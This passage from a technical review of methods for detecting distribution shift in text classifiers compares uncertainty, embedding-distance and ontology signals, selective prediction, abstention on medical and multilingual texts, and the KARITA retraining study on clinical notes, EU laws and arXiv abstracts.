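The regression makes fine-tuned distance somewhat more useful than it would be in a plain detector. Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes, and their embeddings point 80 degrees to either side of a common direction. A typical member of either class has an average cosine distance of 0.97 from the training documents, while an ambiguous document halfway between the classes has an average distance of 0.83. A detector that flags large distances would miss the ambiguous document, but a regression can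 learn from labelled documents that smaller distances carry a higher risk of error.

Chang and colleagues found that fine-tuned distance ranks errors better than measures that ignore the classifier. They did not test the classifier's own probabilities, so their results don't show whether fine-tuned distance beats an uncertainty signal.

### Why a good ranking can give a bad estimate

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of its source documents. Half of the documents have a distance of 0.1, and the classifier gets 98% of these right. The other half have a distance of 0.3, and it gets 82% right. A logistic regression fitted to these documents reproduces both figures, so its average prediction is also 90%.

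Now suppose the company starts receiving documents in another style, which adds 0.2 to every distance but doesn't change accuracy. The nearer half are now at 0.3 and the farther half at 0.5. The regression predicts 82% accuracy for the nearer half and, by extrapolating, 30% for the farther half. It therefore estimates overall accuracy at 56%, although the classifier is still right on 90% of documents. The AUROC stays at 0.72 because adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change the order of the documents.

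Conversely, assigning every document a probability of 0.90 gives the correct accuracy in this example, but the AUROC is 0.5 because all the documents are tied.

Chang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. After fine-tuning, relative distances still help identify risky documents, but a given raw distance no longer corresponds to the same accuracy in a new domain.

The percentages in the table make the errors look larger than they were, because accuracy hardly changed. On average, it fell by 1.04 percentage points across product categories, 0.20 points on later years and 1.83 points across genres. In many cases it rose, such as when a classifier trained on fiction was applied to government documents.

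The average change on later years and its standard deviation of 0.57 points imply that the no-change assumption had a typical error of about 0.6 points. Fine-tuned distance had 236.7% of that error, or about 1.4 points, and the combination had 84.8%, or about 0.5 points. Across genres, the same calculation gives 4.9 points for fine-tuned distance and 2.8 points for the combination.

The results on later years therefore mostly show whether a method reports a loss when the classifier's performance has barely changed. They are weak evidence of how well it would measure a serious failure, such as the steep fall in F1 that Liu and colleagues found on European Union laws.

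### Letting the classifier abstain

A team can use a ranking of documents by how likely the classifier is to get them wrong, even without knowing its accuracy. In selective prediction, the classifier handles only documents whose error score is low enough and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of documents it classifies, and risk is its error rate on those.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 documents wrong, and a team sets aside the 100 documents with the highest scores. If 50 of those are errors, the classifier makes 50 mistakes on the other 900, and its risk falls from 10% to 5.6%. Setting aside 100 documents at random would leave the expected risk at 10%. Researchers often repeat this calculation at every level of coverage and report the area under the resulting curve, where a lower value is better.

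Uncertainty and feature-space distance should catch different errors, because distance can miss ambiguous documents, such as a comment that only some readers find insulting, and uncertainty can miss unfamiliar ones.

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, combined the two signals. In one version, uncertainty is 1 minus the top probability and distance is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The two have different scales, so the method replaces each score with its rank in a reference collection, where a higher rank is more suspect. It then works as follows:

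1. Check whether the document's distance is below a cut-off. If so, treat the document as familiar.
2. If it is familiar and its uncertainty is above a second cut-off, treat it as ambiguous. Its score is its uncertainty rank among all the reference documents.
3. If it is familiar and not ambiguous, its score is its uncertainty rank among the familiar reference documents only. There are fewer of these, so the score stays low.
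4. If it is unfamiliar, its score is (1 − α) times its distance rank plus α times its uncertainty rank, both among all the reference documents. The weight α lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 reference documents are familiar. A familiar comment with an uncertainty rank of 200 among those 600 scores 200. An ambiguous comment with an uncertainty rank of 950 among all 1,000 scores 950. An unfamiliar comment has a distance rank of 980, but the classifier is confident about it, so its uncertainty rank is 100. With α = 0.2 it scores 0.8 × 980 + 0.2 × 100 = 804 and will probably go to a person, but with α = 0.8 it scores 276 and probably will not.

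The unfamiliar documents get a mixture because classifiers can often generalize beyond their training data, so their probabilities are still somewhat informative. The right weight depends on the task and the classifier's quality.

The distance and uncertainty cut-offs are percentiles of the training documents' distances and uncertainties. A team has to choose both percentiles and α by trying different values on a validation set. That set needs true labels, because comparing the resulting risks requires knowing which predictions were wrong. If the labels come from the source period, the chosen α may not suit shifted documents.

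Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, five for detecting toxic language and three for other ambiguous tasks. These are the areas under the risk-coverage curve for a BERT classifier on five of the eight. The scale differs between datasets, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Collection | Top probability | Mahalanobis distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxicity) | 21.8 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
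| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 72.9 | 94.0 | 70.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 342.6 | 322.7 | 302.4 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five levels) | 495.3 | 460.7 | 464.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 4,050 | 5,097 | 4,051 |

With Mahalanobis distance as the distance score, the hybrid did best in 12 of 16 combinations of classifier and collection, but many of its leads were smaller than the variation between training runs. It is more useful as protection against choosing the wrong signal. Distance was about twice as good as the top probability on ParaDetox and clearly worse on Amazon reviews, while the hybrid stayed close to the better of the two signals on both collections.

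### Abstention on medical texts

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) applied selective prediction to diagnosis in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*. Their tasks included using text from the US hospital database MIMIC-III to predict whether a patient would die, and assigning diagnosis codes to records from its successor, MIMIC-IV. They also classified outpatient records from a private collection and ran tests on several sets of mental-health texts. The mental-health sets are small and noisy, so differences between methods on them mean little.

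The study compares the original hybrid with a revised version, HUQ-2. Both combine ranks and need a labelled validation set for tuning, so a hospital must collect cases with confirmed outcomes before using either one.

A classifier that assigns diagnosis codes may be unsure about only one of a record's many codes, so the study compares rejecting the whole record with rejecting individual codes. Suppose a classifier makes 50 yes-or-no decisions on each of 1,000 records, and staff can check 5,000 decisions. Rejecting whole records sends them 100 complete records, including many decisions the classifier was sure about. Rejecting individual codes can pick out the 5,000 most doubtful decisions, but staff may then have to open nearly every record to check about five codes in each. The better choice depends on whether reading the record or deciding on the codes takes more time.

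### Abstention after a shift

In *To Predict or Not to Predict*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) tested abstention on texts from new sources and in new languages. They trained a multilingual BERT classifier to separate simple sentences from complex ones on the ReadMe++ collection in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. They tested it on Wikipedia and Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, and on Simplext, a set of Spanish news articles with manually simplified versions. The average macro-F1 was 0.83 on held-out ReadMe++ sentences, 0.68 on the encyclopedias and 0.67 on the news.

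On ReadMe++, abstaining on the 10% of sentences with the lowest top probability raised macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. (The 0.81 is slightly lower than the average above, although both are for ReadMe++.) If accuracy had also risen from 0.81 to 0.85, the 100 sentences set aside from every 1,000 would have included about 55 errors, compared with 19 in a random 100.

No method was clearly best on the original data. On the new texts, the gains from abstaining were smaller and less stable. Results for Mahalanobis distance and two other detectors of unusual embeddings varied widely, and abstaining sometimes lowered F1. Methods based on Monte Carlo dropout were more reliable. These run the classifier several times (20 in this study) while randomly switching off parts of the network, then compute uncertainty from the average probabilities. They took about 21 seconds per test fold, compared with 5.8 for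 Mahalanobis distance and 1.6 for the top probability, which requires no extra computation if the classifier is already running.

Elsewhere in the paper, Khallaf and Sharoff call Mahalanobis distance the most reliable method overall. They base this on scores combined across languages and several quality measures, including calibration. For a team that wants to abstain on shifted texts, F1 measured after abstention is more relevant, and Monte Carlo dropout does better on it.

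The results of Chang and colleagues look more encouraging for distances. Their fine-tuned distance had an AUROC of 0.845 within product categories and 0.822 across them. But accuracy in their tests fell by only about one point, whereas macro-F1 in Khallaf and Sharoff's fell by about 15. The two studies also use different distances, and only one used a regression to choose the direction. Still, the ranking that Chang and colleagues found under a small shift may not hold under a large one.

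Khallaf and Sharoff also checked whether methods that rank errors well have accurate confidence levels. They measured the accuracy of those levels with expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into 15 confidence bands and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each. For each language, they then correlated this error with AUROC across the methods. A correlation of −1 would have meant that the two measures fully agreed about which methods were better, because a lower calibration error is better. The correlations were between −0.17 and 0.00. The hybrid score, for example, ranked errors consistently well but had much weaker calibration. Chang and colleagues found the same separation between ranking and level on a different task and in other languages.

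### Words or meanings

Chang and colleagues' regressions for whole collections worked best with interpretable measures of language. In *Measuring the gap*, Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026) compared lexical and semantic measures on the harder problem of finding the names, dates, addresses and contact details that hospitals must remove from clinical notes before sharing them. Real notes are hard to obtain, so they had five language models write synthetic ones, and trained small models to mark the private details. The small models label individual words and the drift measures compare whole collections, so the results don't show which documents a classifier will get wrong.

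The losses were much larger than in Chang and colleagues' data. Models trained on 20,000 synthetic texts with addresses had an F1 of 0.997 on similar synthetic texts and 0.027 on real clinical notes. For dates, which have a more regular form, F1 was 0.945 on synthetic texts and 0.430 on the real notes.

Cornelius and Rinaldi correlated 24 drift measures with the loss in F1, which they defined as the gap between the best model trained on real text and the average of those trained on synthetic text. Differences in word frequencies and in word-pair frequencies each had a correlation of 0.54 with this loss, while differences in sentence embeddings had correlations of 0.49 to 0.50. In a straight-line fit, each of the two lexical measures would account for 29% of the variation in the loss and each embedding measure for 24% to 25%, so the lexical measures were only slightly better predictors. Punctuation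 and capitalization had little predictive value.

Much of the correlation may reflect whether the training and test texts came from the same collection. Most measures were higher, and F1 was lower, when the collections differed. A measure that recorded only whether the collections were the same would also correlate with the loss in F1, but it could not predict which of two new collections would reduce F1 more.

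Another experiment avoids this problem by testing only on other collections. The researchers varied the quality filter, the language model that wrote the notes and the proportion of real text in the training data. Vocabulary overlap correlated most strongly with the loss (−0.78), followed by a measure of how the texts spread over clusters of embeddings (0.72) and word frequencies (0.71). Lexical and semantic measures were again nearly equal. These comparisons involve variants of one method for producing training data, so the stronger correlations may not carry over to a new hospital or a later year.

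*How different is different* (Li and Groth, 2024) found a larger difference in favour of embeddings. Li and Groth trained models on 12 collections to recognize entities such as people and places, and tested every model on every collection. The relation between distance and performance was statistically clearer for sentence embeddings (p = 0.002) than for word frequencies (p = 0.042). A p-value also depends on the amount of data and noise, so it doesn't measure how much better one predictor is than the other.

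Differences in the labels had the clearest relation of all (p < 0.0001). But Li and Groth counted the true labels in each collection, which a monitor for unlabelled text does not have. Some pairs of collections also had no entity types in common, so an F1 of zero was unavoidable. Neither words nor embeddings could have predicted one model's drop from 0.87 on BTC to 0.24 on WNUT-17. Both are collections of social-media text, and their word frequencies were the most similar of any pair, but WNUT-17 has additional entity types.

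### Review queues and retraining alarms

Two common uses of a detector have different requirements. A review queue sends the most doubtful documents to people, who can check only a limited number, so it needs a good ranking but can tolerate a very inaccurate estimate of the error rate. A retraining alarm needs a good estimate of accuracy to show whether it has fallen below an acceptable level, and it can work even if the ranking is poor.

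The best candidates for choosing which documents to put in a review queue are the classifier's own uncertainty and, if its embeddings are available, distance in the fine-tuned space. A team with labelled validation data can combine the two. Vocabulary, grammar and word-meaning scores are a fallback when the classifier's internals are hidden, but their AUROCs are about 0.6 or lower, so the queue will contain many correctly classified documents.

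Chang and colleagues recommend fine-tuned distance for comparing documents with one another and with a threshold. Their AUROCs support a threshold set by rank, such as the top 5% of each day's documents. A fixed cut-off is riskier because it depends on the size of the distances, not only their order. In the earlier example, a cut-off of 0.25 would flag half the source documents but all the documents in the new style, although the classifier was no less accurate on the new style.

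If a team ranks each new batch only against itself, the hybrid score can help choose documents for a queue, but it cannot raise an alarm when the whole batch becomes harder. The scores run from lowest to highest whether the batch contains 10 errors or 500. Ranking new documents against a fixed source collection would reveal a change in the scores, but not how much accuracy had fallen.

No label-free method in these studies is reliable enough to use alone as an alarm. The combination of language measures was the best choice in Chang and colleagues' comparison, but on data from later years, the case closest to ordinary deployment, its error was only about 15% lower than that of assuming no change. Elsahar and Gallé's method did better on larger drops in performance, but it requires labelling several other collections.

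A simple alternative is to measure accuracy on a small labelled sample of the new documents. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, found that accuracy on a few labelled examples from the new domain is "a surprisingly strong baseline". At 90% accuracy, 100 random documents give a standard error of 3 percentage points, enough to notice a ten-point fall. Noticing a one-point fall would require a standard error of half a point, which takes 3,600 documents.

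The queue's labels cannot replace this random sample, but the same reviewers can label both. If they check 100 documents a day, the team can take 90 from the top of the ranking and 10 at random from all incoming documents. After 30 days, the 300 random documents give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the team would probably notice a five-point fall but not a one-point fall.

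## Three detectors compared on the same drifting documents

Liu and colleagues ran three detectors, based on an uncertainty signal, a feature-space signal and an ontology signal, on the same clinical notes, European Union laws and arXiv abstracts. Using the same collections makes it possible to measure how far the detectors flag the same documents. The comparison is part of their work on KARITA, a system that uses the flagged documents to choose material for retraining the classifier. They presented the work in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

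### Design

In each collection, the researchers trained a classifier on the earliest documents and applied it to the latest ones.

| | Clinical notes | EU laws | arXiv abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source period | 2008–2010 | 1958–1985 | 1991–2010 |
| Target period | 2017–2019 | 2011–2016 | 2021–2025 |
| Labels | 50 diagnosis codes | 21 subject areas | 30 categories |
| Target documents scored | 6,827 | 2,542 | 113,495 |
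| Macro-F1, source period | 47.5 | 67.0 | 43.7 |
| Macro-F1, target period | 40.7 | 46.8 | 34.9 |
| Macro-F1 in the target period after training on it | 65.8 | 71.7 | 65.5 |

The notes are discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, which dates each note only to within a three-year interval to protect patients' privacy. The classifier for the notes is a Longformer, a language model built for long documents. The classifier for the other two collections is XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa.

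The classifier gets no training on documents from between the two periods, a gap of 25 years for European law, ten years for computer-science abstracts and six years for hospital notes. Few companies would go that long without retraining a classifier, so the losses are probably larger than they would be for a regularly retrained system.

KARITA processes the target documents in batches:

1. It flags a document if the uncertainty rule applies or if its feature or ontology score is in the top 10%.
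2. For each flagged document, it retrieves the three source documents with the most similar embeddings.
3. It varies the terms in those source documents, using synonyms that connect older wording with newer wording. For laws and abstracts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picks three to ten informative terms from each flagged document and suggests alternatives, and a thesaurus adds more. For the notes, privacy rules exclude an outside model, so all the synonyms come from MeSH.
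4. It trains the classifier further on the altered source documents, whose labels are known, and moves on to the next batch.

After the last batch, the adapted classifier labels all the target documents, and Liu and colleagues judge a detector by the F1 of these predictions. This score measures whether the detector's flags lead to useful training material, not whether they identify the documents that the classifier got wrong.

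### How often the flags coincide

The uncertainty rule flagged 27.7% of the notes, 27.5% of the laws and 25.8% of the abstracts. Liu and colleagues also report how many documents were flagged by both detectors in each pair. They take the small overlaps as confirmation that the ontology signal captures something the other two miss.

Unrelated detectors also have small intersections. If one detector flags 27.74% of the notes, another flags 10%, and the two have nothing to do with each other, both will flag about 0.2774 × 0.10 = 2.77% of the notes. Two unrelated detectors that each flag 10% will coincide on 1% of documents. The useful figure is the observed intersection divided by the one expected by chance, shown here in brackets:

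| Flagged by | Clinical notes | EU laws | arXiv abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty and feature | 6.09% (2.20) | 8.03% (2.92) | 4.38% (1.70) |
| Uncertainty and ontology | 3.05% (1.10) | 4.48% (1.63) | 2.71% (1.05) |
| Ontology and feature | 0.37% (0.37) | 1.49% (1.49) | 1.45% (1.45) |
| All three | 0.13% (0.47) | 1.26% (4.58) | 0.62% (2.41) |

The uncertainty and feature detectors flag the same documents much more often than expected by chance on every collection. Some agreement is likely because the classifier computes its probabilities from the same embedding that the feature detector measures. On the laws, the uncertainty detector also flags 80% of the documents that the feature detector flags, so the feature detector is nearly redundant there.

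The ontology signal is only weakly related to uncertainty on the notes and abstracts. On the notes, the two coincide on about 208 documents, compared with 189 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 11, so the difference could be luck. On the abstracts, the overlap is only 5% above chance, but with so many documents the excess is unlikely to be accidental.

The notes are the only collection on which two detectors flag the same documents less often than expected by chance. The ontology and feature detectors would both flag about 68 notes by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7, but they both flag only 25. Document length might explain this. Notes with few concepts will more often have an extreme ontology score, whereas embedding distance may pick out unusually long notes. Comparing the lengths of the notes each detector flags would test this, but Liu and colleagues do not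 report them.

On the laws, the ontology and feature detectors flag the same documents more often than chance would predict, mainly because both tend to flag laws that the classifier is unsure about. Among these uncertain laws, the ontology detector flags 16.3% and the feature detector 29.2%. If their flags were independent within this group, both detectors would flag 4.8% of it, or 1.31% of all laws. The same calculation for the remaining laws adds 0.15%, giving a total of 1.46%, close to the observed 1.49%. On the abstracts, this calculation gives 1.01%, well short of the observed 1.45%, so the two signals have something else in common there.

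When each detector flags only a tenth of the documents, two detectors flag few of the same documents even if their scores are fairly strongly correlated. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.5, their top tenths share 3.2% of all documents. Under the same assumption, the observed intersections of ontology and feature flags correspond to correlations of about −0.26 on the notes, 0.14 on the laws and 0.13 on the abstracts. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that the ontology signal is largely separate from the feature signal, but the evidence for this is the comparison with chance, not the small size of the intersections, and the two signals agree slightly on the laws and abstracts.

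### How many documents the detectors flag together

At least one detector flags 38.4% of the notes, 34.8% of the laws and 37.9% of the abstracts. These figures come from adding the three detectors' flagged shares and correcting for documents that more than one detector flags. For the notes, the calculation is 27.74 + 10 + 10 − 3.05 − 6.09 − 0.37 + 0.13 = 38.4%. A team that sent every flagged document to a person would have to check more than a third of its documents.

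| Flagged only by | Clinical notes | EU laws | arXiv abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 18.7% | 16.3% | 19.3% |
| Feature | 3.7% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Ontology | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.5% |

The ontology detector adds more new documents than the feature detector does, but a random choice would too. The uncertainty and feature detectors together leave 68.4% of the notes unflagged, so flagging a random tenth of all notes would add 6.8%. A random tenth would add 7.1% for the laws and 6.9% for the abstracts, slightly more than the ontology detector adds in each case. New flags are valuable only if the classifier handles those documents badly.

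### Errors among the flagged documents

Liu and colleagues do not report how often the classifier was wrong about the documents each detector flagged, but the overlaps between detectors give a minimum. The classifier gave no label to any document flagged as uncertain, which is always an error for a law. Its error rate on the documents a detector flagged is therefore at least the share of them that were also flagged as uncertain.

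| Share also flagged as uncertain | Clinical notes | EU laws | arXiv abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All target documents | 27.7% | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| Feature-flagged documents | 60.9% | 80.3% | 43.8% |
| Ontology-flagged documents | 30.5% | 44.8% | 27.1% |

By this measure, a law flagged by the feature detector is about three times as likely as an average law to have received no label, and a law flagged by the ontology detector is about 1.6 times as likely. On the notes and abstracts, the ontology detector finds documents that received no label hardly more often than random selection would. It might still find documents with confidently wrong labels, which would make it a useful complement to uncertainty, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether it does.

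The minimum is guaranteed only for the laws. A clinical note may have none of the 50 most common codes, in which case the classifier is right to assign none.

Even for the laws, one reported figure is inconsistent with the others. Liu and colleagues report an average per-document precision of 79.7% for the unadapted classifier on the later laws. A document with no predicted label usually counts as zero in this average, so if 27.5% of the laws had no predicted label, the average could be at most 72.5%. The overlaps and the precision may come from different training runs, or the researchers may have scored empty predictions differently. The percentages in the table are therefore approximate.

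The uncertainty rule also misses much of the classifier's error. On the notes, the classifier found an average of 44.1% of the correct codes per note, so it missed 55.9%. If every note carried at least one of the 50 codes, the notes flagged as uncertain would account for 27.7 of those 55.9 percentage points, or about half. The rest would come mostly from notes to which the classifier assigned some but not all of the correct codes, which the rule cannot flag.

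### Yearly trends

If a signal responds to drift, its average should rise as documents get further from the source period. Liu and colleagues computed yearly averages for the laws and abstracts, but not for the notes, whose dates are too coarse. They report that all three scores trend upward on both collections.

| | First year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws, 2011–2015: feature | 0.551 | 0.580 | +5% |
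| Laws: ontology | 1.536 | 1.526 | −1% |
| Laws: entropy | 0.194 | 0.207 | +7% |
| Abstracts, 2021–2025: feature | 0.655 | 0.673 | +3% |
| Abstracts: ontology | 1.357 | 1.427 | +5% |
| Abstracts: entropy | 0.134 | 0.138 | +3% |

The abstracts fit this description. All three averages rise or hold steady every year. Most of the increase in the ontology score comes in 2024 and 2025, when research vocabulary may have been changing fastest.

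The laws do not fit this pattern. Their ontology score climbed to 1.596 in 2013 and then fell to slightly below its starting value. It peaked only 4% above its 2011 value, while the feature score peaked 9% above its own, although Liu and colleagues say that ontology scores rose more steeply than feature scores on the laws. The ontology score gained slightly more in raw units, 0.060 against 0.050, but the two scores have different scales, so this comparison means little. With only about 500 laws per year and no measure of spread, nobody can tell a trend from ordinary variation.

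The comparison lacks each score's average on held-out documents from the source period, which would show the size of the jump between 1985 and 2011. It also lacks the classifier's F1 in each target year, so the trends show that the documents kept changing but not whether the classifier kept getting worse.

### What a t-SNE plot can show

Liu and colleagues support their account of the three signals with t-SNE plots of the target documents' embeddings. T-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. The ontology-flagged notes form several compact clusters, while the feature-flagged notes follow a broad band. The researchers conclude that the ontology signal flags notes in regions that the other signals cover poorly.

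Such plots are weak evidence for claims about distance. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a reader cannot always infer from a t-SNE plot how well separated the clusters are in the original data. The reason lies in how the method measures closeness. For points i and j at distance d, it computes

p(j | i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

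where σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood around point i. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change and neither does the set of possible plots.

Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances, 1 and 4, gives 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. Every point is now nearly as far from its own cluster as from the other one, yet t-SNE can draw the same two well-separated groups.

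t-SNE is even less suitable for showing outliers. Each point's probabilities add up to 1, so even a point far from everything else has neighbours, and t-SNE draws it near them. Bergam and colleagues prove that in large plots, the gap between one point and the rest can be at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme the outlier. In their experiments, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other points.

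One experiment took RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics and added 1,100 artificial outliers, separated from the articles by a gap nearly as wide as the whole collection. The t-SNE plot still showed the topic clusters, with the outliers absorbed into them. But adding 220 points placed to disrupt the neighbourhoods halved the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the plotted topics separate. A t-SNE plot can therefore hide a large group of unfamiliar documents, yet change sharply when a smaller group is added not far from the rest.

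The plots can still be useful despite these results. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE preserves clusters that are well separated in the original data, and the transformation that adds a constant does not change the order of each point's neighbours. The compact groups in the plot of the notes may well contain documents that were already close together before plotting, such as notes about the same disease. But the plots cannot show how far those groups are from the source documents, because they include no source documents.

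A direct count would be a better test. For each note the ontology detector flagged, a researcher could find its ten nearest neighbours in the full embedding space and count how many of them the detector also flagged. If the flags were unrelated to position in that space, the average would be about one in ten.

### Retraining with one detector at a time

The most direct comparison of the detectors comes from running KARITA with each one alone. Liu and colleagues also ran it with target documents chosen at random. These are the resulting macro-F1 scores:

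| Documents chosen by | Clinical notes | EU laws | arXiv abstracts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.7 | 46.8 | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Uncertainty | 42.5 | 55.0 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| Feature | 51.6 | 44.6 | 23.0 | 39.7 |
| Ontology | 40.9 | 50.5 | 29.7 | 40.4 |
| Random choice | 49.3 | 48.8 | 31.0 | 43.0 |
| All three detectors | 52.1 | 56.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 |

No detector was best on all three collections. The feature detector helped most on the notes, where it raised macro-F1 by 10.9 points, but it lowered the score by 11.9 points on the abstracts. Uncertainty was the only single detector that improved on the unadapted classifier in every collection, although its gain on the notes was small.

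The uncertainty detector's effect on macro-F1 was better and varied less across the collections than the ontology detector's, although Liu and colleagues write that the ontology detector gives "more stable performance across datasets". The uncertainty detector raised macro-F1 by 1.8 to 8.2 points, while the ontology detector's effect ranged from a loss of 5.2 points on the abstracts to a gain of 3.7 points on the laws. The ontology detector also had the lowest macro-F1 of the three on the notes, and its average over the collections is slightly below that of doing nothing.

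The claim is better supported by micro-F1, which gives more weight to common labels. The ontology detector raised micro-F1 by 7.1 points on the notes, 4.5 on the laws and 9.7 on the abstracts, while uncertainty raised it by 5.5, 7.8 and 11.2 points. The ontology detector's gains are a little more even, with a range of 5.2 points against 5.7. Random choice had more even gains than either, at 9.0, 7.2 and 10.8 points, and beat the ontology detector on every collection. It also beat the ontology detector on eight of the nine F1 scores that Liu and colleagues report for both methods, all except macro-F1 on the laws.

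Comparing micro-F1 with macro-F1 shows whether common or rare labels benefited. On the abstracts, the feature detector, the ontology detector and random choice all raised micro-F1 and lowered macro-F1, so the extra training must have improved performance on common labels and worsened it on rare ones. The uncertainty detector raised both scores. A classifier often fails to assign any label when the right one is rare, so uncertain documents may lead the system to retrieve documents with rare labels. Counting the labels of the retrieved documents would confirm or refute this.

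The three detectors together had the highest macro-F1 on every collection, leading the best single detector by 7.2 points on the abstracts, 1.2 on the laws and 0.5 on the notes. When Liu and colleagues tested the notes again with the same settings in another experiment, macro-F1 was 53.1 instead of 52.1. They give no standard deviations, but this difference suggests that leads of about a point could be due to variation between runs. The case for combining all three signals therefore depends heavily on the abstracts.

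Updating a classifier on the documents it is already confident about can make it worse. EATA, an older adaptation method in the same comparison, does this with the target documents, without using any true labels. Macro-F1 rose by 1.2 points on the laws but fell from 40.7 to 28.0 on the notes and from 34.9 to 27.6 on the abstracts. KARITA also lacks labels for the target documents, but it trains on source documents with known labels, so it does not reinforce the classifier's mistakes in the same way.

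### Different numbers of training documents

The detectors did not compete on equal terms, because the uncertainty rule flags more than twice as many documents as either of the others. On the notes, it flags about 1,900, while the feature and ontology detectors each flag about 680. With three source documents retrieved for each flag, uncertainty can supply up to about 5,700 training examples and each of the others only about 2,050. All three together can supply nearly 7,900. (The real numbers are lower if several flagged notes lead to the same source document.)

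The amount of material does affect the result. With all three detectors running on the notes, Liu and colleagues varied the number of source documents retrieved per flag:

| Source documents retrieved per flag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 46.6 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 52.2 |

Training on one document instead of three lowered performance by 6.5 points, even though the flags were the same. Differences of that size between detectors could therefore come from the number of training documents alone.

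The number of retrieved documents only partly explains the scores. On the notes, the feature detector reached 51.6 with at most 2,050 retrieved documents, while uncertainty reached 42.5 with up to 5,700. The ontology detector flagged as many notes as the feature detector but scored 10.7 points lower, so the notes flagged by the feature detector seem to have made better training material. On the other two collections, where these two detectors also flagged equal numbers of documents, the ontology detector scored higher than the feature detector, by 5.9 points on the laws and 6.7 on the abstracts.

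Random choice is harder to interpret, because neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of documents drawn. If it matched the number that the three detectors flag together, the fair comparison is with the full system, and detection added 2.8 points of macro-F1 on the notes, 7.4 on the laws and 18.8 on the abstracts. Random choice would also have had almost four times as many documents as the ontology detector, which could explain why it usually beat that detector. If the random sample was only a tenth of the documents, the ontology detector usually lost to a random sample of the same size, and the full system had more documents than random choice.

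### The effect of extra training

Some of the improvement may not depend on which target documents the system chose. In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the detectors but retrieved source documents deliberately unlike the flagged ones. If the flags helped mainly by leading the system to relevant material, this should have removed most of the gain. On the notes, macro-F1 was still 50.7, 10.0 points above no adaptation and only 1.5 points below the full system. On the abstracts it was 36.4, a gain of 1.5 points, and on the laws 44.2, a loss of 2.6.

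For the notes, most of the gain seems to come from training longer on source notes with varied medical terms, almost regardless of which notes are used. Removing the synonyms but keeping the retrieval lowered macro-F1 to 48.1, so the added terms account for some of the gain. For the laws and abstracts, the choice of source documents clearly mattered.

The final scores are suspicious for the same reason. On the notes, the adapted classifier scored 52.1 on the target period, while the original classifier scored 47.5 on its own period. On the abstracts, the scores were 49.8 and 43.7. If adaptation only undid the effect of time, the score should return to about its original level. Either the later documents are easier to classify, or the original classifier had not learned all it could from the source data. Testing the adapted classifier on held-out source documents would distinguish the two,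 because an improvement there could not come from adapting to drift.

The comparison also lacks a control in which training continues on randomly chosen source documents, with synonyms, without using the target documents. The gain over that control would measure what detection and retrieval contribute together.

### Changes in the labels

Two of the collections also changed in ways that none of the three detectors measures. The coding system for the notes changed when US hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 and ICD-10). MIMIC-IV uses ICD-9 codes up to 2015 and ICD-10 codes from 2016, so the source and target periods are entirely on opposite sides of the switch. Liu and colleagues converted the older codes to ICD-10 with standard software.

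Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found that the switch to ICD-10 was a major source of shift in the same hospital database. They trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2019 to predict deaths in hospital, then tested every model on every year. Both the data and the models' results fell into two groups, before and after the switch, even though they had merged the codes into a few dozen broad chapters to reduce its effect.

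They used the codes as inputs, while KARITA's classifier has to predict them, so the size of the effect may differ. But converting the codes is difficult because ICD-9 has about 13,000 codes and ICD-10 about 68,000, so one old code can correspond to several new ones. A source note may carry a converted code that no hospital coder would have chosen for the same text in 2018. This labelling causes a concept shift that does not change the words, concepts or embeddings of the notes. Retraining on source notes cannot fully correct the shift, because those notes carry the converted codes.

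For the laws, the mix of labels changed. In *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022) split the same 65,000 laws, with the same top-level subject areas, once at random and once by date. The split by date used laws up to 2010 for training and laws from 2012 to 2016 for testing. The label mix differed nine times as much between training and test laws in the split by date as in the random split. Macro-F1 was 76.5 with the random split and 64.4 with the split by date.

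The label mix cannot be the only cause of such losses. On biomedical articles, Chalkidis and Søgaard found that the label mix differed 29 times as much in the split by date as in the random split, but macro-F1 fell only from 75.9 to 74.9. They suggest that the larger training set and the many examples of most labels protected the classifier. The wording of the documents also changes in a split by date, so the two effects cannot be separated in this comparison.

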